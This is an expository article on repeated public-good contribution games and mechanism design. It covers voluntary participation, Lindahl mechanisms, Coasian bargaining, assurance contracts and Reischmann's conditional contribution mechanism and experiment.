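# Dynamic and static mechanisms for repeated public-good contributions, and when repetition can replace exclusion

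## The repeated contribution game

A public good is a good that one person can enjoy without leaving less of it for others. It is "pure", or "non-excludable", when nobody can keep anyone from enjoying it. Street lighting, national defence and clean air are standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. A theatre can turn people away at the door, so economists call its performances club goods. Fish stocks in the sea are hard to fence off, but every fish one boat catches leaves one fewer for the rest.

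Somebody has to pay for a public good, but each person who benefits would rather someone else did. Free riding means enjoying what others have paid for without paying. The free rider problem can occur even when nobody free rides. In its worst form, everyone waits for someone else to pay, so the good is never produced and there is nothing to free ride on.

Game theory studies situations in which each person's result depends on what the others choose. Mechanism design starts from the result a group wants and looks for rules that would lead self-interested people to it. Many important contributions to public goods, such as dues, emission cuts and upkeep, are due repeatedly, so people can respond this year to what their neighbours did last year.

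### One round

Four people have 10 tokens each. Each decides privately how many to put into a common pot and keeps the rest. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four, including the person who put it there. CORE Econ's *Experiment 1 Public goods game*, a classroom exercise, has the same rule with 20 tokens each, and so does the experiment that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran in Zurich. They write the payoff of person *i* in a group of *n* as

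$$\pi_i = y - g_i + a\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n), \qquad 0 < a < 1 < na,$$

where *y* is the endowment, $g_i$ is the person's own contribution and *a* is what each token in the pot pays to each member. Here *y* is 10, *n* is 4 and *a* is 0.4. Because *a* is below 1, a token in the pot returns less to its owner than a token in the pocket. Because *na* is 1.6, the same token returns more than it costs to the four together.

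| Others who contribute all 10 | Payoff from contributing 10 | Payoff from contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 10 |
| one | 8 | 14 |
| two | 12 | 18 |
| all three | 16 | 22 |

Keeping the tokens earns a player 6 more in every row, so it is the best choice whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. The game therefore has a single Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing alone. In this equilibrium, nobody contributes and everyone ends with 10. If all four had contributed everything, each would have had 16. A lone free rider among three contributors gets 22, and a lone contributor among three free riders gets 4.

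The linear game is an extreme case, since with most public goods a person would gain from buying the first unit even alone. Saijo and Yamato (2009), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, use an example with two people who value an amount *y* of the good at 2 ln *y* and 3 ln *y*, where each unit costs one unit of money. The marginal value to the second person is 3/*y*, so that person pays until *y* reaches 3. At that level the marginal value to the first person is only two thirds, so the first person pays nothing. Their combined marginal value is 5/*y*, so the efficient amount is 5, and the one-shot equilibrium provides some of the good but too little. This matters for repetition because people end up in the one-shot equilibrium when cooperation breaks down, and the better off they are there, the less they have to lose.

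### Many rounds

In the repeated game, the same four people play a single round, called the stage game, again and again. A strategy specifies a person's contribution in every round after every possible history of play. Theorists compare streams of payoffs using a discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a person gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff two rounds away has weight δ², and so on. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 16 in every round forever is worth 16/(1 − 0.9) = 160 today, and a payoff of 10 in every round is worth 100.

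The discount factor can also include the chance that the game stops. If a player values a payoff next round at 0.95 of the same payoff now, and the game continues with probability 0.8, then δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. A patient player in a group that is likely to dissolve may therefore behave like an impatient player in a stable group.

Repetition does not help if everyone knows which round is the last. Suppose there are ten rounds. In round ten, nobody can be rewarded or punished later, so the table above applies and nobody contributes, whatever has happened before. Everyone can foresee this in round nine, so a threat to stop contributing in round ten gives nobody a reason to contribute in round nine. The same argument then applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. This reasoning, called backward induction, holds for any number of rounds as long as everyone knows which is the last.

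The argument assumes that people care only about their own tokens, can carry the reasoning through, and know that everyone else is like this too. Fehr and Gächter told their participants that the game would last exactly ten rounds, and derived the standard prediction of zero contributions in every round, whether groups stayed together or changed each time. In the experiments that Ledyard (1993) surveyed in *Public Goods*, however, contributions began at roughly half the level that would be best for the group and fell over the rounds.

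The unravelling also depends on what players can do to each other. Fehr and Gächter cite a 1989 result by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen that purely selfish players in a finitely repeated dilemma can keep up cooperation in every round but the last if they can ostracise someone. Exclusion can therefore sustain cooperation in a finite game even though the threat to stop contributing cannot.

Without a known last round, backward induction cannot start. Another round may always follow, so people can make their later contributions depend on what others contribute now. One such plan is to contribute 10 as long as everyone has contributed 10 so far, and otherwise contribute nothing. If the other three follow it, a free rider gains 6 tokens now (22 instead of 16) and loses 6 in every later round (10 instead of 16). The critical discount factor is the lowest δ at which the discounted later losses are at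 least as large as the gain.

Repetition adds equilibria, but universal free riding in every round is still one of them, because a person who contributes when the others never do gets 4 instead of 10. Theorems about repeated games mostly establish that cooperation is possible, and seldom that a group will cooperate.

### Staying out and not paying

Suppose the four write an agreement under which each member pays 10 tokens every round. A person can fail to cooperate by not joining, or by joining and not paying. Either way, if the other three pay, that person gets 22 in that round and the others get 12 each.

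Members and outsiders differ in what the others can do about them. A member has accepted rules that may provide for bills, inspections or fines, whereas an outsider has accepted none. An outsider also decides earlier. In Saijo and Yamato's model, everyone first chooses whether to join, and those who join then play the mechanism knowing who else has joined. In the four-person example, the three who remain after one person declines still do better by paying. Each token they put in returns 0.4 to each of them, 1.2 in all, so they get 12 each by contributing everything and 10 by contributing nothing. The outsider can work this out before declining. The three could punish the outsider by not contributing, but each would lose 2 tokens a round. If a second person left, the remaining two would no longer gain by paying, because each token would return only 0.8 to them in total.

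Part of the literature uses "non-participation" in a different sense. In the classic evolutionary models described in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025), a person who opts out receives a small fixed payoff, better than the result when everybody free rides and worse than the result when everybody cooperates. In the running example, that might be 12 tokens, whatever the others do. This person is not a free rider, because they don't receive the good either. The 2025 model adds a parameter for the effect that people who opt out have on the good available to the rest, and the sign of that effect determines whether the freedom to opt out supports costly punishment. When the good is non-excludable, however, people who stay out cannot give it up. They keep their 10 tokens and receive 0.4 of everything the others contribute.

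### What a designer can do about an outsider

The designer may be a government, the drafters of a treaty or the founders of an association. Leonid Hurwicz, whose work from 1960 onwards began the field, defined a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns those messages into an outcome (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). For a public good, the outcome is the amount of the good provided and the amount each person pays. The contribution game is a simple mechanism in which the message is the number of tokens a person contributes.

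Designers differ in what they can do about somebody who stays out. Some can compel the outsider to join and pay, as taxpayers must, and in the running example everyone then gets 16. Others can exclude the outsider, who then keeps 10 tokens, receives nothing from the pot, and so prefers to join if joining brings 16. A designer who can do neither may still be able to influence what the other people contribute later, so that the outsider gets 22 today and less from then on. Compulsion requires something like a state, and exclusion requires a good that people can be kept from using. Countries that want to limit global warming have no world government to tax them and no way to keep one country from benefiting from a stable climate. They can only respond to an outsider by changing their own future contributions, and the question is when such responses can replace compulsion or exclusion.

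A static mechanism runs once, or runs in each round without regard to earlier rounds. A dynamic mechanism has rules that depend on behaviour in earlier rounds. Ten rounds of the contribution game with the same multiplier are a static mechanism, even if the players keep track of the past and act on it. An agreement that requires 10 tokens from each member if everyone contributed in the previous round, and nothing otherwise, is dynamic. Players in a static mechanism have to keep track of past behaviour and agree on what it means themselves, while a dynamic mechanism builds both into its rules.

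Much recent work on dynamic mechanisms still relies on exclusion. In *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025), each participant spends a budget of artificial credits over many rounds, so spending more now leaves less influence later, but the goods are assumed to be excludable. In *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025), an agent who rejects the dynamic mechanism once gets only the outside option in all later rounds. This penalty is severe if the outside option is poor. For a non-excludable good, however, the outside option includes whatever the others continue to provide, so it improves as they cooperate more. Joining has to be better than this outside option, a requirement that Saijo and Yamato call the voluntary participation condition.

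### Where the question came from

David Hume argued in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the whole project will fail if he does not do his part. He thought a thousand people could not, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The two neighbours need neither a magistrate nor a fence, because each knows that if he stopped working, the other would too.

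The modern theory begins with the economist Paul Samuelson, who worked out the conditions for an efficient amount of a public good in 1954. His follow-up note, *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, summarised the rest of the result, that no decentralised market or voting procedure could reach that amount. People gain by sending "false signals" about how much they want the good. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) took up Hume's point about size and proposed offering private benefits to those who join, such as cheap insurance for union members. This remedy still relies on exclusion, because a union that cannot keep outsiders from enjoying what it wins for everyone can keep them from the insurance.

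Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 surprised economists, who had generally taken Samuelson's pessimism as settled, with a mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy. This holds at least when a person's wealth does not affect how much they want the good. Each person reports what a project is worth to them. If the reports add up to more than the cost, the project goes ahead and each person pays the cost minus the sum of the others' reports. If four people value a 40-token project at 12 each, each pays 40 − 36 = 4. No one can lower that payment by lying, because it does not depend on their own report. But the four payments total only 16 tokens, 24 short of the cost. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the budget by requiring only that honesty be each person's best choice on average, given what they expect of the others. As the Royal Swedish Academy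 of Sciences points out, their mechanism is feasible only if participation is mandatory.

Groves and Ledyard (1977) had meanwhile balanced the budget in another way in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods: A Solution to the "Free Rider" Problem*. In their analysis, which they describe as static, a government collects messages from consumers, chooses the amount of the good and sets each consumer's tax by fixed rules. The equilibria are efficient. Consumers may send any message, true or false, but they cannot decline the tax. Many more mechanisms followed, and economists came to think they had solved the free rider problem in theory. Saijo and Yamato disagree because the earlier designers had implicitly assumed that everyone takes part.

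## What one-shot mechanisms assume about people who stay out

Groves and Ledyard's tax scheme could leave a person worse off than if they had kept their money and had no public good at all. Wakayama and Yamato (2019), in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, call this the scheme's main drawback. Leonid Hurwicz in 1979 and Mark Walker in 1981 designed mechanisms that avoid it by meeting a requirement called individual rationality. Suppose person *i* starts with money $\omega_i$, and the mechanism leaves that person with $x_i$ of it and an amount *y* of the good once everyone has joined. If $u_i$ measures how well off the person is, individual rationality requires

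$$u_i(x_i,\, y) \;\ge\; u_i(\omega_i,\, 0).$$

The zero on the right is the amount of the good that a person gets by staying out. For a non-excludable good this is the wrong number, because the others may go on providing some. Saijo and Yamato put the amount that the others provide, $y_{-i}$, in place of the zero. The result is their voluntary participation condition:

$$u_i(x_i,\, y) \;\ge\; u_i(\omega_i,\, y_{-i}).$$

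People prefer more of the good to less, so this condition is at least as hard to meet as individual rationality. The right-hand sides of the two conditions differ by the value to an outsider of what the others provide. This difference is zero if someone can keep the outsider away from the good, or if the others provide nothing without the outsider. Individual rationality is therefore an adequate test for a mechanism only in these two cases. Relying on it for a public good means assuming that a person who stays out gets none of the good, which is the exclusion assumption.

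In the four-person token game, an agreement that everyone contributes 10 is individually rational, since each person gets 16 instead of 10. It fails the voluntary participation condition because a person who stays out alone gets 22.

Saijo and Yamato make the condition lenient in one respect by assuming that, if the others could settle on several amounts without the outsider, the outsider expects the smallest. A mechanism that fails the condition would therefore lose even people who are pessimistic about what happens when they stay out.

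### Two people and a Lindahl price

Hurwicz's and Walker's mechanisms lead to Lindahl allocations, in which everyone gets the same quantity of the public good but people pay different prices per unit. The prices add up to the cost of a unit, and at these prices everyone wants the same quantity. The outcome is efficient and individually rational. Hurwicz also showed that, under suitable conditions, Lindahl allocations are the only efficient and individually rational outcomes that a mechanism can reliably produce in Nash equilibrium.

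The two people from the earlier example, here called Ann and Ben, value an amount *y* of the good at 2 ln *y* and 3 ln *y*. Ann has 3 units of money and Ben has 4. The efficient amount is 5, where another unit is worth 0.4 to Ann and 0.6 to Ben, so these are their Lindahl prices. Ann pays 0.4 × 5 = 2 and Ben pays 0.6 × 5 = 3, which leaves each with 1. Ann's payoff is 1 + 2 ln 5 = 4.219 and Ben's is 1 + 3 ln 5 = 5.828.

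If Ann stays out, Ben is the mechanism's only participant and buys 3 units for 3. Ann keeps all her money and enjoys the 3 units, so she gets 3 + 2 ln 3 = 5.197. If Ben stays out, Ann buys 2 units and Ben gets 4 + 3 ln 2 = 6.079.

| Who joins | Amount of the good | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 5 | 4.219 | 5.828 |
| only Ben | 3 | 5.197 | 4.296 |
| only Ann | 2 | 2.386 | 6.079 |

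Ann and Ben each do better by staying out while the other joins. If neither joins, none of the good is provided, which is infinitely bad with logarithmic valuations. Each will therefore join if sure that the other won't. Individual rationality rules out nothing in this example, since any allocation with some of the good is better than having none.

A different way of sharing the cost would not get both to join. Ann needs at least 5.197 to join and Ben needs at least 6.079, or 11.276 in total. The most they can get together is 10.047, from the efficient amount.

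### How general the failure is

Saijo and Yamato prove that Lindahl mechanisms fail the voluntary participation condition in every economy of Ann and Ben's kind, with any number of people from two upwards. In such an economy person *i* values the good at $\beta_i \ln y$, values money at face value and has more money than $\beta_i$. The proof is short. A member's Lindahl bill equals $\beta_i$ whoever else joins. Write *Y* for the sum of everybody's β. By joining, person *i* pays $\beta_i$ and raises the amount of the good from $Y-\beta_i$ to *Y*, which changes their payoff by

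$$\beta_i\left[\ln\frac{Y}{Y-\beta_i}-1\right].$$

This is negative unless $\beta_i$ is at least 63 per cent of $Y$ (the exact share is 1 − 1/*e*). Two people cannot both have 63 per cent, so someone always prefers to stay out. Ben has 60 per cent and Ann 40, so neither would join. If Ben's β were 4 instead of 3, he would have two thirds and would join, but Ann still would not. If we added a second person with Ann's β and a second with Ben's, nobody could have more than half, and each of the four would prefer to stay out when the other three joined.

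The failure is less sweeping when preferences are Cobb-Douglas, which means here that a person's payoff is α ln *x* + (1 − α) ln *y*. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on private consumption, and a member's Lindahl bill is the fraction 1 − α of their money. For *n* identical people, joining pays only if α is no higher than a threshold α(*n*), which solves

$$\frac{\alpha\ln\alpha}{\alpha-1}=\ln\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

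| People in the group | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold α(*n*) | 0.5 | 0.202 | 0.082 | 0.029 | 0.0016 |

In a group of ten, joining is worthwhile only for people who would put at least 97 per cent of their money into the public good. When people differ, the threshold applies to whoever would contribute least, and that person prefers to stay out if their α is above it. Saijo and Yamato's 1999 paper assumed identical people, and the later theorems remove that restriction. Saijo and Yamato take the shrinking threshold as support for Olson's view that large groups are less likely to provide a public good.

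Plain voluntary contribution, with no bills, also fails the condition. In the one-shot equilibrium, Ben pays for 3 units and Ann pays nothing, so Ben gets 4.296. If Ben can visibly opt out beforehand, Ann is left alone and buys 2 units, and Ben gets 6.079. He would not gain by contributing nothing without notice, because Ann, expecting his 3 units, would have bought none.

### The premises of the general theorem

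These results might be peculiar to Lindahl prices or to voluntary contribution. To rule that out, Saijo and Yamato drop the requirements that a mechanism be efficient and individually rational. They keep two weak premises, that the mechanism has an equilibrium and that people's payments match the amount produced, and add a third that depends on the size of the group.

For two people, the assumption is the Robinson Crusoe condition, which says that someone who joins alone gets the outcome that is best for them. So Ben buys 3 units when Ann stays out. Under this condition, no mechanism can get both people to join if the larger β is less than about 1.65 times the smaller. This covers Ann and Ben, because his β is 1.5 times hers. A mechanism can get both to join if their valuations are very unequal. With β values of 1 and 10, for example, the person with the higher value could pay for nearly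 all of the efficient 11 units, the other could pay 0.09, and both would gain by joining.

For larger groups, the additional premise is contribution monotonicity, which requires that the total paid by existing members does not rise when one more person joins. Equivalently, the total paid by the rest does not fall when a person leaves. Lindahl mechanisms and voluntary contribution both have this property in the economies above.

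Under a mechanism that satisfies contribution monotonicity, the others pay no more when a newcomer joins, so each unit of money the newcomer pays adds at most one unit to the good. If the others already provide so much that another unit is worth less to the newcomer than a unit of money, the newcomer loses by joining. Ann is in this position, because with Ben's 3 units in place, the next unit is worth two thirds to her and would cost her 1. The theorem requires only one such person in the group, and with logarithmic valuations like Ann's and Ben's, the person who values the good least always qualifies.

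### Cutting provision when someone is missing

Contribution monotonicity requires that existing members not contribute more when new members join. It therefore rules out punishing someone for staying out by having the others contribute less, and the theorem does not apply to mechanisms that do this.

The others don't have to stop contributing altogether to remove the gain from staying out. In the token game, a player who joins gets 16, and an outsider gets 10 plus 0.4 of whatever the other three put in. If those three cut their total contribution from 30 tokens to 15, the outsider would also get 16. Each of the three would then get 11, instead of the 12 they would get by contributing everything.

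Saijo and Yamato consider an extreme case in their closing remarks. If only the designer can produce the good, and the designer cancels the project unless everyone joins, then anyone who stays out gets none of it, and an individually rational mechanism should work well. They add that the designer must then be able to stop everybody else from producing the good. Otherwise, once Ben learned that Ann had not joined and the project was cancelled, he would buy his 3 units anyway. The designer therefore doesn't need the power to exclude outsiders, but does need the power to stop people who joined from producing the good themselves.

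People sometimes punish others even when it lowers their own payoff. Saijo and Yamato mention experiments they ran with Timothy Cason and others on voluntary contribution with optional participation, in which cooperation emerged through spiteful behaviour. Their theory predicts no cooperation in that setting, and they leave the conflict unresolved. In a one-shot game, people who care only about their own payoff have no reason to carry out a threat to punish someone who has already chosen to stay out, but repetition could give them one.

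### Bargaining among the people who turn up

A designer may be unnecessary if people can bargain their way to an efficient outcome. The Coase theorem, which goes back to a 1960 article by Ronald Coase, holds that they will do so if property rights are clear, everyone is fully informed and negotiation costs nothing. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) object that a voluntary agreement must also leave people free not to negotiate. In their two-stage game, people first decide separately whether to take part, and then those who take part bargain efficiently among themselves. The good is either provided in full or not at all.

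In a made-up case with the same structure, six neighbours could build a footbridge that costs 30 and is worth 12 to each of them. Whoever turns up builds it if it is worth more than 30 to them together, and they split the cost equally. Two people would therefore not build it, since it is worth only 24 to them, but three would.

In one kind of equilibrium, exactly three people turn up. Each of them pays 10 and gains 2, while the three who stay at home gain 12. Nobody gains by switching, because if one of the three left, the other two would not build, and a fourth person who came would pay for a bridge that was coming anyway. This outcome is efficient, but the neighbours have to settle which three of them will pay, and there are twenty possible trios. In another equilibrium nobody turns up, because one person alone cannot get the bridge built. If all six choose at random with the same probability,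 each turns up with a probability of about 0.195, at which turning up and staying at home are equally good. Three or more of them then turn up only about 9 per cent of the time.

Dixit and Olson likewise find outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. The bridge example suggests why small costs can matter so much. When the smallest sufficient group pays, a group with one fewer member would not have found the project worthwhile, so the whole group's surplus is less than one person's benefit. If a project needs 100 people and is worth 12 to each, each gains less than 0.12 by turning up, and the inconvenience of attending a meeting could outweigh that gain.

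Dixit and Olson then outline a kind of coercion that restores efficiency. In a game like theirs, it would be enough to compel people to take part in the negotiation, because by assumption those who take part reach an efficient agreement among themselves. Compulsory attendance is a milder power than taxation, but it still requires someone with the authority to enforce it.

Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had people play the Dixit–Olson game in a laboratory. The outcomes fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, and the gap between prediction and outcome was greatest in larger groups, where the theory is most pessimistic. Letting people talk before they chose did little to help them coordinate on the efficient group. Wakayama and Yamato cite these results as support for Dixit and Olson's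 simulations, in which each person becomes less likely to join as the group grows. The experiment supports the claim that people staying out causes inefficiency, but the theory overstated the problem in large groups.

A defender of Coase could call the footbridge an unfair test, because the theorem requires clear property rights and nobody owns the right to keep others off the bridge. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, therefore look at goods from which the owner can exclude people. In their example, two families live on an island without electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If the families split the cost of the better cable equally, each gains 8.

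Suppose instead that family A refuses to contribute and family B buys a cable alone. B can keep A from using it, but once the cable is there, B would rather sell A access. If they split the value of access equally, B ends up with 5 from the cheap cable and 4 from the good one, so B buys the cheap one. A pays 10 for access worth 20 and gains 10, which is more than the 8 it would gain by joining at the start. B's power to exclude A does not make A join, because both families know that B will not use it.

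The same happens in larger groups if outsiders can strike a good enough bargain afterwards. In Ellingsen and Paltseva's model, only six of ten potential club members join if outsiders keep two thirds of the gains from later access and the fixed cost of the good is negligible. The quality of the good is then lower than if all ten had joined.

These results depend on what "voluntary" means. Ellingsen and Paltseva follow Dixit and Olson in assuming that a person can refuse to hear offers for as long as they like. They regard this assumption as uncontroversial, but they also assume that a person who has refused cannot make an offer in the meantime, which they call debatable. *Confining the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva 2016) models the contract negotiations in more detail. With two people, every equilibrium that meets its consistency requirement is efficient, whether or not participation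 is compulsory. With more than two people and voluntary participation, every such equilibrium is inefficient in some situations, and public goods tend to be underprovided because people abstain strategically. The freedom to stay out of the negotiations may therefore do no harm for a pair like Hume's two neighbours, but when there are three people, each can leave the other two to make the agreement.

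### How many people join

When some people stay out, others may still join and provide the good. Furusawa and Konishi (2011), in *Contributing or Free-Riding?*, look for groups that meet two conditions when members can share the cost in any way they like. First, no member would gain by leaving and enjoying what the rest would still provide. Second, no other group that meets the first condition could form and make all its members better off. Ann and Ben cannot form such a group together, but either can alone. Furusawa and Konishi prove that such a group always exists and that the outcome is usually inefficient. There may be several, and some may not include the person who values the good most. Similar reasoning underlies the result that, in simple models, a stable climate treaty has about three members.

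Wakayama and Yamato ask which mechanism gets the most people to join. They compare plain voluntary contribution with mechanisms that are efficient for whoever joins. In their model, everyone has the same Cobb-Douglas preferences and the same amount of money, and everyone joins with the same probability, set so that joining and staying out are equally attractive. They focus on this equilibrium because identical people would find it hard to agree on who should pay.

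With two people and α = 0.7, each person joins an efficient mechanism with probability 0.95 and the voluntary one with probability 0.90. With a third person, these probabilities fall to 0.67 and 0.70, so people are now more likely to join the voluntary one. An efficient mechanism gets its members to provide more of the good, which also makes staying out more attractive. When the other two join, the third person gains 1.03 by staying out of an efficient mechanism and 0.53 by staying out of the voluntary one. In all the calculations with three or more people, the voluntary mechanism has the higher participation rate, except where everyone joins both.

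The decline with group size is steep under either kind. These are their figures for α = 0.5, with the average number of joiners that they imply:

| People in the group | Chance that each joins, efficient mechanism | Chance that each joins, voluntary contribution | Average number who join (efficient / voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 2.0 / 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 1.8 / 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 1.7 / 2.3 |

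Whether there are three people or a hundred, about two of them pay.

Voluntary contribution can attract more participants than the efficient mechanisms and still give lower payoffs, because those who join it contribute less. With α = 0.5 and ten people, it provides on average only 70 per cent as much of the good, and payoffs are about 8 per cent lower. It gives higher average payoffs when people care very strongly about the public good. With α = 0.1, it does so in groups of six or more, and the advantage is 13 per cent in a group of ten. With α = 0.2, the advantage begins at eleven people and stays below 2 per cent. At the higher values of α that Wakayama and Yamato tabulate, from 0.3 to 0.9, the efficient mechanisms give higher payoffs in groups of every size up to 500, even though fewer people join them in groups of three or more.

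## Conditional commitments within a single round

Saijo and Yamato's theorem for larger groups does not apply if the others contribute less when somebody stays out. The four people with 10 tokens each can arrange this by signing the agreement "I contribute 10 if all four of us do, and otherwise nothing." If three have signed, the fourth gets 16 by signing and 10 by refusing, because one refusal keeps all 40 tokens out of the pot. Under plain voluntary contribution, refusing would keep out only the fourth person's 10 tokens, and that person would get 22.

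If one person refuses, nobody contributes and everyone keeps 10, whether or not the others sign. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and it is better if the other three have signed. There is still an equilibrium in which nobody signs, because a person who expects the others to refuse gains nothing by signing.

The agreement works without exclusion or a later round. It requires the three who signed to keep their tokens if the fourth refuses, even though each would get 12 if all three contributed anyway.

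### Provision points with refunds

A provision point is a threshold for total pledges. If pledges reach it, the organiser collects them and produces the good; otherwise, the organiser returns the money. The four-person agreement is a provision point of 40 tokens.

In 1984, Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal analysed thresholds when each person gives either a fixed sum or nothing. The refund removes the fear of paying for a project that fails, but people may still want to leave the paying to others. If the threshold in the token game is 30, there is an equilibrium like that in the footbridge example: exactly three people contribute and get 12 each, while the fourth gets 22.

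In 1989 Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analyzed a mechanism in which people choose how much to pledge. Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* quotes an example from the economist Alexander Tabarrok, in which a good costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. Any set of pledges that adds up to exactly $800, with nobody pledging more than $100, is an equilibrium, because a person who pledged a dollar less would lose the good. Everyone pledging nothing is also an equilibrium, since no one would pay $800 alone. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that if implausible equilibria like this one are set aside, and people know one another's valuations, they produce the good whenever it is worth more than it costs.

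For a bridge, the natural threshold is the cost, which the organiser usually knows. The token game has no natural threshold, because every extra token adds to the good, so the organiser has to choose one. Reischmann (2015), in *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods*, points out that a designer who does not know people's preferences may choose so badly that nobody contributes. For example, if one of the four gets nothing from the pot, a threshold of 40 fails, while a threshold of 30 could have persuaded the other three to contribute.

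### Paying people when the project fails

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, adds a bonus to the refund. An entrepreneur promises to produce the good if enough people pledge, and otherwise to return every pledge with some extra money. Suppose all ten people in the $800 example have to pledge $80, and the bonus is $5. Someone who pledges gains $20 if the other nine pledge and $5 if they don't, while someone who doesn't pledge gets nothing, because the contract needs all ten pledges. Pledging is strictly better whatever the others do, so it is no longer an equilibrium for nobody to pledge.

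This depends on every pledge being necessary. If the good cost $640 and the entrepreneur needed only eight pledges of $80, exactly eight of the ten people would pledge in equilibrium. With fewer than eight pledges, someone who hadn't pledged would do so to get the bonus or to complete the contract. With eight, the other two each get $100 of value without paying and would get only $20 by pledging. The bonus therefore prevents the project from failing but doesn't prevent free riding.

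The entrepreneur also has to know a good deal about what people want, and bears the loss from a wrong guess. If one of the ten values the good at only $60, that person will not pledge $80 when the other nine do, and the entrepreneur owes $45 in bonuses. Tabarrok's paper also analyses the case where people do not know one another's valuations. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is hard to find many people who value a good above some floor, and that the entrepreneur's profit grows only with the square root of the number of consumers. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok reports that a 2017 experiment by Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas found that the contracts increased provision.

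### Letting people choose their own thresholds

Reischmann's conditional contribution mechanism does not need the organiser to set a threshold. In its simplest form, each person can contribute everything or nothing and names a number *k*, meaning "I will contribute if at least *k* people do, counting me." The outcome is the largest group of contributors whose conditions are all met. In the four-person game, naming 1 means always contributing and naming 5 means never contributing. If all four name 4, all four contribute. If three name 3 and one names 5, the three contribute and the fourth gets 22.

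Reischmann proves that an outcome can be a Nash equilibrium exactly when nobody would prefer that no one contributed. With four people and a return of 0.4, an equilibrium can have zero, three or four contributors. If only two people contributed, each would get 8, less than the 10 they could have kept.

To narrow this down, Reischmann assumes that people play repeatedly, respond to the last round and avoid messages that others could exploit. When nobody is contributing, naming 2 is exploitable because it could leave a person with 8, whereas someone who names 3 gets at least 12 if they have to contribute. Once all four contribute, naming 3 becomes exploitable because a person who does so may contribute with only two others and get 12 instead of 16, so a cautious person names 4.

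Under these assumptions, an outcome is stable if and only if it is Pareto-efficient (nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off) and everyone who values the good prefers it to no contributions. In the four-person game, outcomes with three or four contributors qualify. With three, each contributor gets 12 and the outsider, who would lose by joining, gets 22. The stable outcomes are therefore Pareto-efficient, but one person may still free ride, which reduces the group's total payoff from 64 to 58.

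When people can contribute any amount, allowing each person only one conditional offer can leave them stuck at low contributions. In one of Reischmann's examples, five people each offer a tenth of their money on condition that the total reaches half of one person's money. Anyone who raises their own offer either pays more without getting more from the others or makes the agreement collapse, so nobody does. If each person can make two offers, they can use one to keep the current agreement and the other to propose a better one. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2019) found that almost 80 per cent of outcomes were Pareto-efficient when participants in their experiment knew everyone's valuations.

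The mechanism requires no taxes, compulsory membership or knowledge of people's valuations, but somebody or something must carry out the offers. Jörg Heitzig's *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) describes countries doing this through domestic laws that state how much each will contribute for every level of contribution by the others. His one-shot mechanism also has many equilibria, good and bad. The outcomes that no group could improve on by changing its members' commitments together are exactly those in the core, where no group could do better by providing the good on its own. The outcome with the highest total welfare may lie outside the core, as it does in his example of three countries that cut emissions.

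### The experiment in Heidelberg

Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested the all-or-nothing version on 195 people in fixed groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, each person had 10 points and could put all or none of them into a project that paid every member 6 points per contributor. Some groups used plain voluntary contribution. In the others, each person chose a condition from "contribute in any case" to "contribute in no case", and a computer worked out who contributed. In 15 groups, everyone knew that all members valued the project equally. In the other 24, each person had a one-in-five chance of getting nothing from it and knew only their own valuation.

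| Contribution rate, rounds 11 to 20 | Conditional mechanism | Voluntary contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's valuation known | 93% | 60% |
| Only own valuation known | 81% | 53% |

The rates in the lower row cover only people who valued the project. When valuations were known, contributions started at similar levels under both rules, then fell under voluntary contribution and rose under the conditional mechanism. In the last four rounds, every conditional group with known valuations had four or five contributors, which are the efficient outcomes in this game. With private valuations, 75 per cent of the outcomes in those rounds were efficient, and contributions dropped sharply at the end. Reischmann attributes part of the drop to people who tried to free ride on an agreement that needed their participation, which reduced their group's contributions to zero.

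People were less cautious than the theory assumes. At least 93 per cent of their messages were sensible responses to the previous round, but only 41 per cent with known valuations and 53 per cent with private ones were also safe from exploitation. Even so, 14 of the 20 conditional groups reached a steady outcome, and all 14 outcomes were efficient, as the theory predicted. One reason may be that a few cautious people are enough. With these payoffs, if two members will contribute only if all five do, either of them would get at most 28 by leaving, compared with 30 by staying, even if the other three contribute regardless.

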